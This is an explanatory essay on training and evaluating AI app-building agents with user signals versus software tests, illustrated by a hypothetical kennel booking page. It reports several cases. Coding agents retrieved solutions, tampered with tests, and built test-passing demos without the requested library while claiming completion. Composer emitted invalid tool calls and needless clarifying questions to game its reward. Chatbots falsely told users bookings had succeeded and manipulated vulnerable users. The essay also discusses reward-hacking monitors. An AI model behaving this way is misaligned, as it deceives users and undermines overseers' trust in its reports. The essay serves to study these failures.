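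Replit depends less on any one commercial signal than Lovable does. A version of its agent that raised the publish rate by making previews look more finished would still have to pass a benchmark that operates the app.

### What the signals are known to change

Lovable uses commercial signals to decide which pieces of advice its agent receives, and Replit uses them to decide which versions of its agent to launch. Lovable's software also tracks how difficult a job has become and whether the agent is making progress or starting to repeat itself, and it can route parts of the job to a different model. This is close to routing on the stuck rate. Lovable gives models more work based on how they perform in tests of complete builds, with human judgment as the final check.

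No company is known to train a model's weights on publishing, retention or payment. The nearest case is Base 1, a model that the app builder Base44 launched in June 2026. Base44 belongs to Wix, a website-building company. According to Calcalist's *Wix's Base44 builds its own AI model*, Base44 further trained an existing open-source model on its own usage data and continues to train it in simulated environments. The Next Web's *Base44 launches Base1, its own AI model for vibe coding* (2026) puts the data at tens of millions of user interactions.

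Base44 says it can see what users asked for, what broke, what they accepted or rejected and, above all, whether the app actually worked. It doesn't explain how it determines whether an app worked, which is the hard part. Checking for error messages is easy, but it wouldn't catch the problem with Marta's booking form, which runs without any. On an earnings call, Wix's chief executive, Avishai Abrahami, said that Wix keeps training Base 1 on what works better for users and that the secret is knowing which results are good, but he didn't explain how Wix knows (StatementDog, *Wix.com Ltd. (WIX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

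Base44's founder, Maor Shlomo, has a more openly commercial aim. He told Globes' *Wix wonderkid launches large language model* that the company looks for the pattern behind apps that attract a lot of traffic and would like to build it into the model, so that the model can advise users on design and features. He described this as a problem the company still had to solve. If it does, the choice of signal will matter. Marta's kennel has 12 places and needs only a few dozen visitors a month, but a model that had learned from the busiest apps might advise her to add a newsletter and a sharing button when she needs a form that prevents double bookings.

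Lovable also has its own models. In August 2026 it said that models it had trained further were handling a meaningful share of app building, and that it optimizes for the finished application, including the time and money spent on it. It did not say what reward it used in training. In a job advertisement for a researcher in this area, Lovable mentions reinforcement learning and asks for experience with evaluations that predict user satisfaction. This fits with training on what users do, or with training on automatic tests and using satisfaction as a check.

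There are practical reasons to hold back from training on these signals. Marta published on the fourth day, after dozens of messages, and a reward based on that event would have to be spread across everything the agent had done until then. The price list would get as much credit as the third attempt at the calendar. The problem is worse for retention and payment, which come even later. A company could train a second model to predict publication from early events and use its predictions as a faster reward, but the Qwen Team's objection would then apply: a strong agent learns to exploit a fixed proxy.

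### Published apps that nobody opens

Publishing an app takes one click, and a published app may be of no use to anyone. Lovable's *Enterprise features July roundup* (2026) notes that some apps "get built for a moment in time" and that nobody opens them again, although they may still be published and connected to data. A daily check now flags any app that has had no edits or visits for a period the business customer can set, and the customer can have such apps deleted automatically. Lovable doesn't say how many there are, but there were evidently enough to justify the feature.

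Research on programmers suggests a similar gap between how much software is made and how much is used. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* At the top of that range, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. A company that measured coding activity would therefore have seen a much larger gain than one that measured releases, and one that measured downloads would have seen less than either.

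The comparison is only partly fair to app builders. Downloads depend on public attention, which doesn't grow with the supply of software, so flat downloads don't prove that the additional software is worse. Marta's page was also never meant for the general public. Still, the study gives a reason to expect that an increase in the publish rate will lead to a smaller increase in use.

Lovable can answer that its users' apps do get visitors. CommunityOne's *50M Projects Built on Lovable* repeats figures from Lovable's own data report of 50 million projects and 720 million monthly visits to apps made on the platform, or about 14 visits per project per month. The average would be the same if one project in a hundred had 1,440 visits and the rest had none. Popularity on the web is usually very uneven, so the real distribution is probably closer to that than to an even spread, though many of the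 50 million projects were never published and could not have had visitors.

An abandoned app is not always a failure. Someone who builds a page for a wedding has no use for it a month after the wedding, and the publish rate correctly counts it as a success. A measure that adds some evidence of use would help, such as the share of published apps that get a visitor other than the owner within a month. The records exist, since Lovable's daily check already includes visits and Plushcap mentions a dashboard where Replit's customers can follow the traffic to their apps. An agent that got more people to publish empty pages would score badly on this measure, but the measure would not catch faulty booking forms. If a form let two customers book the same kennel, both would count as visitors.

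### Staying because it is hard to leave

Replit's history shows that retention can be a poor measure of satisfaction. Asplund's interviewee recalled that Replit's early users were mostly students, teachers and young software engineers. Many of them built an application on Replit and then moved it to a cloud provider such as Google or Amazon, which they considered more reliable. They looked like dissatisfied customers in the retention figures, even though they had built applications good enough to be worth moving.

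Replit responded by building its own hosting, and its customers also changed. By the time of the interview, most were business people without technical training who knew no other way to build software. The former leader said deployment, usage and storage best predicted long-term retention, but one of these also makes it hard for customers to leave. In principle, a company that replaced the first kind of customer with the second would have higher retention even if its agent did not improve.

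Defenders of the signal can reply that an empty project doesn't lock anyone in. Marta's bookings tie her to the builder, but she has them only because the page worked for a while. Retention is therefore decent evidence that an app was once worth something, but weaker evidence that the agent still serves her well. If the builder doubled its price or the agent got worse at making changes, she might complain but stay.

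A better reply is that lock-in largely cancels out in an A/B test, because users in both groups find it equally hard to switch builders. It doesn't cancel out if the new version of the agent changes how hard it is to switch. Suppose the new version adds a login page and the builder's own database to every app, including apps that would have worked without them. More users would stay, and the test would correctly attribute this to the new version. Some would stay because the additions were useful, but others only because leaving had become harder. A company that kept choosing versions by retention could end up increasing lock-in without anyone having proposed it.

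Lovable has begun to let business customers run their apps, with the data, in their own Amazon or Microsoft cloud accounts, which makes it easier for them to leave. If they keep using Lovable's agent after moving their apps, that will be some evidence about the agent itself. But these organizations have technical staff, so their choices won't reveal much about customers who don't, such as a kennel owner.

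Companies could also split retention by what users come back to do. A user who subscribes only to keep a page online is paying for hosting. A user who returns to start a second project has chosen the agent again more or less freely, because nothing is stored in the new project yet. Marta's return to change her prices falls in between, since she needed the agent for the change but could not have taken the page to a competitor.

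### Paying for repairs

Payment costs users more than the other signals, so they are least likely to give it carelessly. But advertising and annual plans can distort it. Wix told investors that it would put all the savings from Base 1 into sales and marketing, so a rise in the number of paying customers this year will partly reflect advertising. More of Base44's customers are also choosing annual plans, according to StatementDog's transcript. A customer who pays for a year in advance looks loyal for twelve months even if they stop using the product, and at the time of the transcript, the first of Base44's annual customers were only just approaching their renewal dates.

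The more serious worry is that app builders usually charge for the agent's work whether or not it succeeds. According to Sacra, Base44 sells subscriptions at $16, $40, $80 and $160 a month, with a metered allowance of credits. Replit also uses credits and bases its charges on effort, according to Amplifying's *Replit Agent*. Lovable now uses one credit balance for both building and running an app.

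Marta needed three requests to get the right week onto her calendar. If each request used credits, she paid for two failures and a success. The effect on the company depends on how much of her monthly allowance was left. If she had credits to spare, the failures used the company's computing time and brought in no extra revenue. If she was about to run out, they may have led her to upgrade to the next plan, and in the records her upgrade would look the same as one from a customer whose business was growing.

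However, Lovable found that stuck users are more likely to leave, which gives a company a strong reason to prevent the need for repairs rather than sell them. How strong depends on how many users leave for each one who upgrades. At Base44's prices, a user who moves from the first plan to the second adds $24 a month, and a user who cancels the first plan takes away $16, so two upgrades make up for three cancellations. If failed repairs drove away more than three users for every two they pushed into upgrading, they would cost the company money even before it paid for computing. If they drove away fewer, they could be profitable, at least until people heard about them.

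Computing costs used to strongly discourage companies from selling repairs. Base44's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, was close to zero at the beginning of 2026, so extra work for paying customers earned little or nothing on average. With Base 1, Wix expected the margin to reach about 60% in the second half of the year. Cheaper models benefit users in most ways, but they also let a company keep more of what it earns from an unnecessary repair.

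There is no public evidence that any company has made its agent worse to sell credits, but a company could make its agent worse without intending to. This could happen if it ran many A/B tests and kept the versions with the highest paid conversion, and some of those versions won because users ran out of credits sooner. Replit watches cost together with sentiment and shipping, which should catch the most obvious cases, where users pay more, complain more and finish less.

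Detecting subtler cases would require separately counting the credits users spend while stuck. Lovable's judges already identify those sessions, so the company could calculate their share of all credits spent under each version of the agent. If that share rose along with paid conversion, part of the new revenue would come from the agent's mistakes.

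## The case for judging agents by whether the software works

The app builder couldn't tell from anything Marta did in her first two months that her form accepts double bookings. A short program could find out in seconds by opening the page in two browsers, requesting the last free kennel from both at once and checking that only one request succeeds. An engineer can run the same test on every new version of the agent before any customer uses it. The result doesn't depend on how polished the calendar looks, how confidently the agent describes it or what a subscription costs. A test can also check things Marta will never see, such as whether one customer could read another's home address.

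### How a test becomes a reward

Most training tasks of this kind come from GitHub, where open-source projects keep issues (written reports of bugs or missing features) next to the pull requests that resolved them. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team turns these records into tasks. The team's software takes a merged pull request, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its state before the fix. The agent receives the issue and the old code and writes its own fix. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Before accepting a task, the software checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix.

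A common training method called GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with each other. In its simplest form, attempt i gets the advantage

A_i = R_i − R̄,

where R_i is its reward and R̄ is the average reward of the group. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the two passing attempts get 0.75 and the other six get −0.25. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

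A company can check whether software works without waiting for users to react, so it can run the check as often as its computers allow. But the check needs tests that suit the task, and nobody has written any for Marta's page.

### ViBench and the agent that clicks through the app

Two agents might build Marta's page with different databases and code structures, so a test written for one version's code would not run on the other. ViBench, the benchmark that Replit uses alongside its A/B tests, avoids this problem by testing only what a user can do. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks based on records of real projects and covering 15 applications. According to Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check*, the team wrote plain-English requirements with no technical constraints, plus test plans describing how a person would use the finished product. One example is a booking system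 for a barber shop.

A coding agent builds the app from the requirements. An evaluating agent then follows the test plan in a browser, clicking through a booking or playing a round of the party game Mafia. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps.

Of the nine models in the original study, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a fully correct result on the first try 46% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached 42%, and no model with downloadable weights exceeded 12%, although some of them were competitive on SWE-bench. Scores have risen quickly since. By May 2026, on a larger set of 24 applications, Opus 4.8 was passing 87.8% of the tasks that involved building an app from scratch, and GPT-5.5 was passing 86.5%.

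Replit developed ViBench with Georgian, an investment firm that owns part of Replit, and runs it about ten times a week to decide what to release. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) provides an outside check and also has an agent test new web apps in a browser. Claude Fable 5.2 led that benchmark on December 3, 2026, with a score of 83.5%. Each app faces 20 to 60 tests, so at that rate an app with 40 tests would fail six or seven.

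These scores depend on the grader as well as the app. Until November, an app passed one of Vals AI's tests if 90% of the steps succeeded. Vals AI raised this to 100% and graded the same apps again, and all the scores fell. It also added a second model to review every failure, because the testing agent had caused some failures itself.

ViBench also measures how well agents add features to existing apps. When Zhong and colleagues supplied a clean reference app, adding a feature was easier than building an app from scratch. But seven of the nine models did worse when extending an app they had built themselves, because errors from the first build compounded. Marta's agent was in this position when she came back to change her prices. Testing only the first build would not have shown how hard the agent had made it to change the app later.

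The method can find only the faults that the test plan covers. If the plan includes only one customer booking one kennel, Marta's form passes. To catch the double booking, someone has to think to test two customers booking it in the same second.

### Tests that fail correct fixes and pass wrong ones

Before accepting a task, the Qwen Team's software checks that one correct fix passes the tests. Other correct fixes could still fail, and wrong ones could pass. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured how often this happens in SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks made from GitHub issues.

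The researchers had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, look for test requirements that an agent could not infer from the issue or the existing code. When a model suspected one, it wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed on that detail, then ran the tests. The researchers counted a task as flawed only if the tests rejected an alternative that the model considered reasonable. They found that 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55%, were flawed. The true share may be somewhat lower, because when two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements without seeing the models' verdicts, both agreed with the models on 33.

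For example, one task was to add a warning to pandas, a data-analysis library, that a feature would be removed. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the test required the exact text from the original fix. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and passed, while four others failed only because their wording differed. By the formula above, the two that passed get an advantage of 0.75 and those four get −0.25, so the model learns to reproduce a sentence it was never shown, even though all six attempts did what the issue required.

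Flawed tests also make tasks look harder than they are. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Engineers often drop tasks that a model never solves, but these tasks barely affect training, because the advantages are all zero when every attempt fails. The flawed tasks that harm training are those the model sometimes solves, like the pandas task, and this filter keeps them.

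Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which training on the original tasks brought no improvement. Each set had only three training runs and their results overlapped, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but every audited run gained more on average than every original one.

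The tests also often passed wrong fixes. About 26% of the distinct passing fixes were wrong, and another 37% were doubtful. The researchers counted a fix as wrong only if they could produce a script showing that it broke something that had worked before. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes made no detectable difference to the trained model's scores. But those scores came from benchmarks whose own tests accept wrong fixes, so they could not have shown whether the model was writing fewer wrong fixes.

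OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier advice to use the benchmark. The best models had reached 80.3%. A model that solved every sound task would get only about 70%, so at least ten points must have come from broken tasks, where tests accept incomplete work or demand details that the model happened to guess or remember.

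### Shortcuts to a passing test

A model in training can also pass a sound test without solving the problem. The Qwen Team reviewed its model's training attempts and found that in 4.3% of them the model had retrieved a copy of the solution. Those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. Tampering with the test machinery was about twice as common but less successful, because the team had already closed many of the gaps that let it work. Because attempts that retrieved a solution passed more often, further training would make retrieval more common.

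The team therefore added a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt, including commands, network access and opened files, and penalizes suspicious steps such as searching for the original pull request. Another agent regularly reviews new attempts for shortcuts the monitor does not yet recognize, and the team adds them to the monitor's list. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model passed with a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

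Adding the two shares gives the ordinary test score, which fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. Anyone who compared the two models only on passing tests would have picked the one that cheated in two-fifths of its successes. However, the same monitor shaped the training and defined cheating in the results, so any shortcut it missed would count as an honest solution.

A test suite misses much of what a user asks for in a web page, so the Qwen Team used models as judges. Its first judge scored screenshots and source code against a checklist of about 26 items per task. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of comparisons between individual pages. A reward has to score individual pages, so this is a serious weakness. Models trained with judges of this type learned to write longer and longer code because length raised their scores.

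In the replacement, a planning model writes a list of clicks and keystrokes, a browser carries them out and records what happens, and a judging model compares the recording and the code with the checklist. Training on this reward gave better test scores without the growth in code. In another experiment, the team generated four attempts per task and trained the model on those the interactive judge chose, and its score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The planner writes the whole list before the first click, which saves computing time but means it can't add steps to check something odd that appears on the screen.

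Lovable's judge had ranked a hollow build near the top. The company builds every test app more than once because one good result can be luck. When people, the judges and outside rankings disagree, its engineers inspect the builds to find out why.

### A demo in place of a library

Even when the tests are fair and the agent doesn't look up the answer, it can pass without delivering what the user requested. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, gave two coding agents a working data table and asked them to rebuild it with a different web framework. The result had to be a library, meaning code that other programmers can use in their own apps. The agents were GitHub's Copilot command-line tool running Claude Opus 4.7 and the same tool running GPT-5.5. Each did the job three times under each of three conditions:

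- The agent had no access to the tests.
- The agent could run the tests, but its instructions called them "a development aid, not as the goal".
- The agent could run the tests, and its instructions left out that warning and some of the guidance on how to work.

A correct library would pass all 222 browser tests. The agents could see only each test's name and whether it passed.

Without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. With access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The researchers examined the code to check whether the library itself handled four areas, including sorting, selecting rows and resizing columns. In 7 of the 12 runs, at least one of these areas worked only in a demo page, and the library's own version was missing or unused.

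To confirm this, they disabled parts of the library and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the tests did not depend on the library. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

A browser can't operate a library directly, so the tests ran on a demo page that the agent wrote. Putting the features straight into that page was enough to pass. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Another delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, then reported that it had finished the job.

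GPT-5.5 did this in five of its six runs with tests available, and Claude did in two of six, both without the warning. In the remaining GPT-5.5 run, the agent never ran the tests, and it built a real library and scored 161. Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests in every run without access to the tests, but none when it had access, even in its better runs.

The experiment covered one task and 18 runs, so it doesn't show how common the behavior is. The agents had access to the tests, but the experiment involved no training. Using the tests as a reward would probably make the behavior worse, since a demo with an empty library would get the same reward as one with a working library.

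Testers could close this gap by supplying their own page that uses the library. Ma and colleagues already had to write such pages to score the runs without tests, because the agents in those runs had built no demos. An empty library would fail on such a page, but someone has to foresee the problem before writing the test. Marta would be harder to protect because she wants a page, not a library. Code packed into one page would work for her until she asked for the same calendar somewhere else.

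### Working code that maintainers would refuse

Project maintainers look for problems of this kind when they review code, so their decisions are a useful check on test scores. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68% of those, which shows how much such decisions vary.

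After adjusting for that, METR found that about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers' reasons included poor style, damage to other parts of the code and, in some cases, failure to solve the problem. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the pull requests written with Claude Code. Those came from ordinary project work, where authors can usually revise their code after a review.

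In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to build such judgments into a benchmark. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and listed the faults that would make them refuse a solution. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

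In one task, Opus 4.8 had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, it sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of the output passes. If a programmer later changes the function to also save warnings in a file, the file will contain only the first line of each.

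### New apps and existing ones

A company can measure some of this hidden quality by giving an agent existing code and asking for a change. Lovable (2026) did this in September when it compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5. It ran every task five times at three levels of reasoning effort, which determine how much the model reasons before it acts. The table shows how Fable 5.1's scores differed from Fable 5's.

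| Type of work | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building new apps | −1.4% | −0.9% | −2.7% |
| Fixing existing code | +11.9% | +12.1% | +17.2% |
| Visual design | +1.6% | +2.7% | +3.5% |

All three gains in fixing code are statistically significant, but for new apps only the loss at high effort is significant. A company that tested only new apps would have kept Fable 5 or seen no reason to switch. Yet Lovable says changing existing apps is the largest category of work its users do. If the two scores are weighted by how often users do each type of work, Fable 5.1 is ahead at high effort once fixing makes up about 14% of the total.

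Some of the gains may come from efficiency rather than better repairs. Lovable's score combines how closely the result matches the request, whether the model checks its own work, and how efficiently it uses tokens, but Lovable doesn't publish how much each counts. Fable 5.1 cost 31% to 39% less per task when fixing code and 3% to 7% more when building new apps, so efficiency could account for some of the difference in both directions.

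Tests of first builds can also give conflicting results. On the Vals AI benchmark, which counts only working features and runs the models in different agent software, Fable 5.1 scored 78.7% on new apps and Fable 5 scored 75.3%. Whether the newer model is better at new apps therefore depends on who runs the test and what they count.

Lovable combined these results with a commercial signal, users getting stuck. The benchmark suggested that Fable 5.1 was good at repairs, so Lovable began sending it stuck sessions, along with longer and more complex work, while its A/B tests continued.

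The combination makes sense because tests are proxies too, and they miss different problems than users do. Suppose Marta's kennel takes no arrivals on Sundays, but she forgot to say so in her first prompt. An agent could pass every test written from that prompt and still let customers book Sunday arrivals. Marta would notice the first such booking and ask for a correction, which the company would have on record. A test could catch a bug that lets two customers book the last free kennel, but Marta would learn of it only when both arrived.

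## The case that training on user behavior drifts from user welfare

Critics of training on user behavior start from the fact that users react to what they notice, and an agent can change what they notice without changing the app. For example, it can polish the preview or not mention a fault. A signal such as the publish rate depends partly on the app and partly on what the user believes about it. Training uses only the signal, so it reinforces whatever behavior raises the signal most easily. If persuading the user is easier than repairing the app, the agent will mostly learn to persuade.

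Reassurance is easier to train than correct code because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model already shows now and then. To prevent double bookings, Marta's agent would have to account for two customers booking at once, choose a way to lock a slot and get the code right. Telling her that the form is ready for customers takes one sentence, which the agent probably writes in many sessions already. That sentence therefore appears sooner in training and needs smaller weight changes to become common.

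This can happen without anyone intending to deceive users. But the argument assumes that users miss a good share of the faults and that persuading them is easier than improving the code. Either assumption can fail, and a small hypothetical example shows where.

### One hundred builds

Suppose an app builder's users finish 100 builds, 60 that work and 40 that don't. Users publish 50% of the working builds and 40% of the broken ones, because most faults don't show in the preview. That makes 46 published apps. The company tries two changes to its agent. One makes five more builds work. The other fixes none of the broken builds but makes them look as convincing as the working ones.

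| Version of the agent | Working apps published | Broken apps published | Total published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| Five more builds work | 32.5 | 14 | 46.5 |
| Broken builds look as convincing as working ones | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The repairs raise the total by 0.5 and the persuasion by 4, so persuasion earns eight times as much credit. Persuasion also puts four more broken apps online, while the repairs reduce the number online by two. An agent that repaired all 40 broken builds would have the same publish rate as one that repaired none and persuaded every user to publish, since both would reach a total of 50.

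The factor of eight doesn't depend on the two publish rates. Full persuasion closes the gap between them for 40 builds and the repairs close it for five, so the ratio is the same whether users publish 40% of broken builds or 10%. The repairs add more publishes than persuasion only if persuasion closes less than an eighth of the gap, which here means raising the publish rate of broken builds from 40% to less than 41.25%.

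Repairs are more likely to add more published apps than polish does when users notice more faults. Suppose a polished preview raises the publish rate of broken builds by two percentage points, regardless of the starting rate. In the original example, the polish adds 0.8 published apps and the five repairs add 0.5. If users published only 10% of broken builds, the polish would still add 0.8, but the repairs would add 2.

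Waiting longer before counting apps also favors repair over persuasion. Suppose the company counts only the apps that are still online after a month, and that owners take an app down when they discover a fault. If owners have discovered half of the faults by then, full persuasion adds 2 apps to the count and repairs add 1.5. If they have discovered three-quarters, persuasion adds 1 and repairs add 2. Repairs add more than persuasion once owners have discovered more than about 58% of the faults by the time of the count.

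Effort can also reverse it. If convincing users about 40 builds took more than eight times as much work as repairing five, the repairs would give more signal per unit of work.

The publish rate also penalizes candor. If the agent warned users about suspected faults, and they then published only 20% of the broken builds, the total published would drop from 46 to 38. Repairs prompted by the warnings would recover some of that loss, but the agent would have to fix 27 of the 40 broken builds to bring the total back to 46.

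A broken app can still be better than no app. Marta's form has taken bookings for two months without a double booking, and she would have lost some of those customers if a warning had kept her from publishing. So some of the additional users who publish a broken app in the example may be glad they did. How much persuasion hurts them depends on how serious the consequences of the hidden fault are, and a spoiled weekend for one dog owner is far less serious than a leak of every customer's home address.

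### Goodhart's law

In the example, publishing is at first weak evidence of quality, because 65% of published apps work, compared with 60% of all builds. After full persuasion, 60% of published apps work, so publishing is no longer evidence of quality. The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of breakdown in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

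Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a company tests 20 versions of its agent and keeps the one with the highest publish rate, the winner was probably lucky as well as good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. The expected true gain is the measured gain multiplied by V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the true values and N is the variance of the noise. If V and N are equal, the expected true gain is half the measured gain. The improvement is smaller than it appears, but choosing a higher score still means choosing a better agent on average.

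Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization goes beyond the range where the proxy was informative. Among ordinary apps, a careful layout may well go with careful code, because the same effort produced both. If training pushes a model toward the most impressive layouts, it may produce apps unlike the ones where that link held. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this variant especially scary because behavior can change sharply and with little warning.

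Causal Goodhart means raising the metric without advancing the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades. Persuasion in the hundred builds is an example.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Something similar can happen in training even if the model has no goals of its own, because the training procedure favors whatever earns the reward.

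How bad the drift gets depends on rare cases. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are, and that a long tail of such gaps favors the strong form. For a coding agent, the worry would be a few phrases or visual effects that make almost any user publish almost anything.

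### When the objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a machine's objective omits something people value. In their model, a person is better off with more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force tradeoffs between them. The machine keeps improving a fixed proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. They proved that, under certain conditions, the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

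They illustrate the model with four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. The same arithmetic works for an app builder. Suppose the attributes are finish, building speed, correctness and security, none can fall below zero, and the user's welfare is the sum of all four. The agent starts with 1 each for finish and speed and 7 each for correctness and security, so the user's welfare is 16. The company's proxy is finish plus speed.

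At first the optimization raises welfare, because giving up a little correctness and security frees resources for much more finish and speed. Anyone who checked halfway would conclude that the proxy was excellent. When all four attributes reach 5, welfare is at its maximum of 20. But the proxy is only at 10, so the optimization continues until finish and speed are about 7.1 each and correctness and security are zero. Welfare is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

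Welfare in this version can't fall below 14.1 because the omitted attributes stop at zero. The theorem's unlimited loss requires at least one omitted attribute that can become bad enough. Security is plausibly one, since a serious leak can cost a small business more than its app was worth.

The other assumptions fit coding agents less well. The result assumes that the attributes compete for resources, but a stronger language model can improve the layout and the code together, so correctness may rise even while training favors finish. It also assumes that the proxy leaves the attribute out completely, but the publish rate partly reflects correctness because users notice some bugs. The result applies most directly to faults that users don't notice before the company records its signal.

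The loss also depends on the proxy staying fixed, and companies revise theirs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can avoid the loss if each new proxy contains the attributes that matter most at that point and the machine doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. Another remedy is to keep the omitted attributes from changing while the machine optimizes the rest. Cursor does roughly this when it uses test suites to block an update that breaks the model's ability to solve coding tasks. Both remedies work only for attributes that somebody has thought of and can measure.

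### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Cursor had to revise its reward at least twice while training Composer on live use. The first problem involved tool calls, the formatted requests an agent uses to read files or run commands. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward.

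Suppose Composer had a 10% chance of completing a task, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt would average −0.8, while a broken call would carry no penalty because examples with broken calls were discarded from training. Those examples therefore could not have reinforced broken calls directly. Each failure probably made valid attempts at similar tasks less likely, and because probabilities add up to 1, everything else became more likely, including broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the discarded examples and counting them as negative.

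The second problem was subtler because the behavior was sometimes right. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question score worse than making a risky edit. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Engineers saw the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

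Cursor had wanted its completion tool, Tab, to hold back in a similar way, but users use an agent to do the work. Cursor doesn't say how it changed Composer's reward. It could have added a small penalty for each question, so that asking was worthwhile only when it prevented a larger loss.

In both cases Composer avoided judgment rather than persuading anyone that bad code was good. Still, the incidents support the first half of the critics' argument, because Composer learned an easier way to improve its score than writing better code.

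Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit than a simulation does, since every step from data collection to the reward formula is a possible weak point. They reply that users who need working code will object when the model games the reward, so each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That inference is correct, but critics deny that the reward captures what users want.

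The clarifying questions weaken this reply. Users could see them, and presumably some were irritated, yet the reward kept favoring questions until engineers looked at the editing rate. Irritation is even less likely to correct faults that users can't see. When an agent says a form is finished but has left in a fault that allows double-booking, nobody complains and no monitored rate falls. The reply is more convincing for Cursor's own customers, many of whom read and run the code, than it would be for a company whose customers see only a preview.

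### A booking agent that lied

In an earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, and the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error.

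The chatbot had ordinary safety training and at first behaved almost without fault. The researchers collected positive and negative ratings, trained the chatbot on them with KTO (the method the Qwen Team later adapted as Span-KTO), and repeated the cycle with the new version. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds across the settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

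The attempts to prevent this only partly worked. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In Marta's case, a filter might stop the agent from making false claims about the form, but the agent might then ask whether a small kennel really needs online bookings. She might agree and publish a page with a telephone number instead, which the company would record as a success.

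The researchers also mixed in conventional safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training material. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, but it improved the models' results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the models looked safer than they were.

In another setting, modeled on therapy conversations, only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging something harmful. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from hints about their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them. This earned the most reward because doing the same with everyone would have lowered its ratings from the other 98%.

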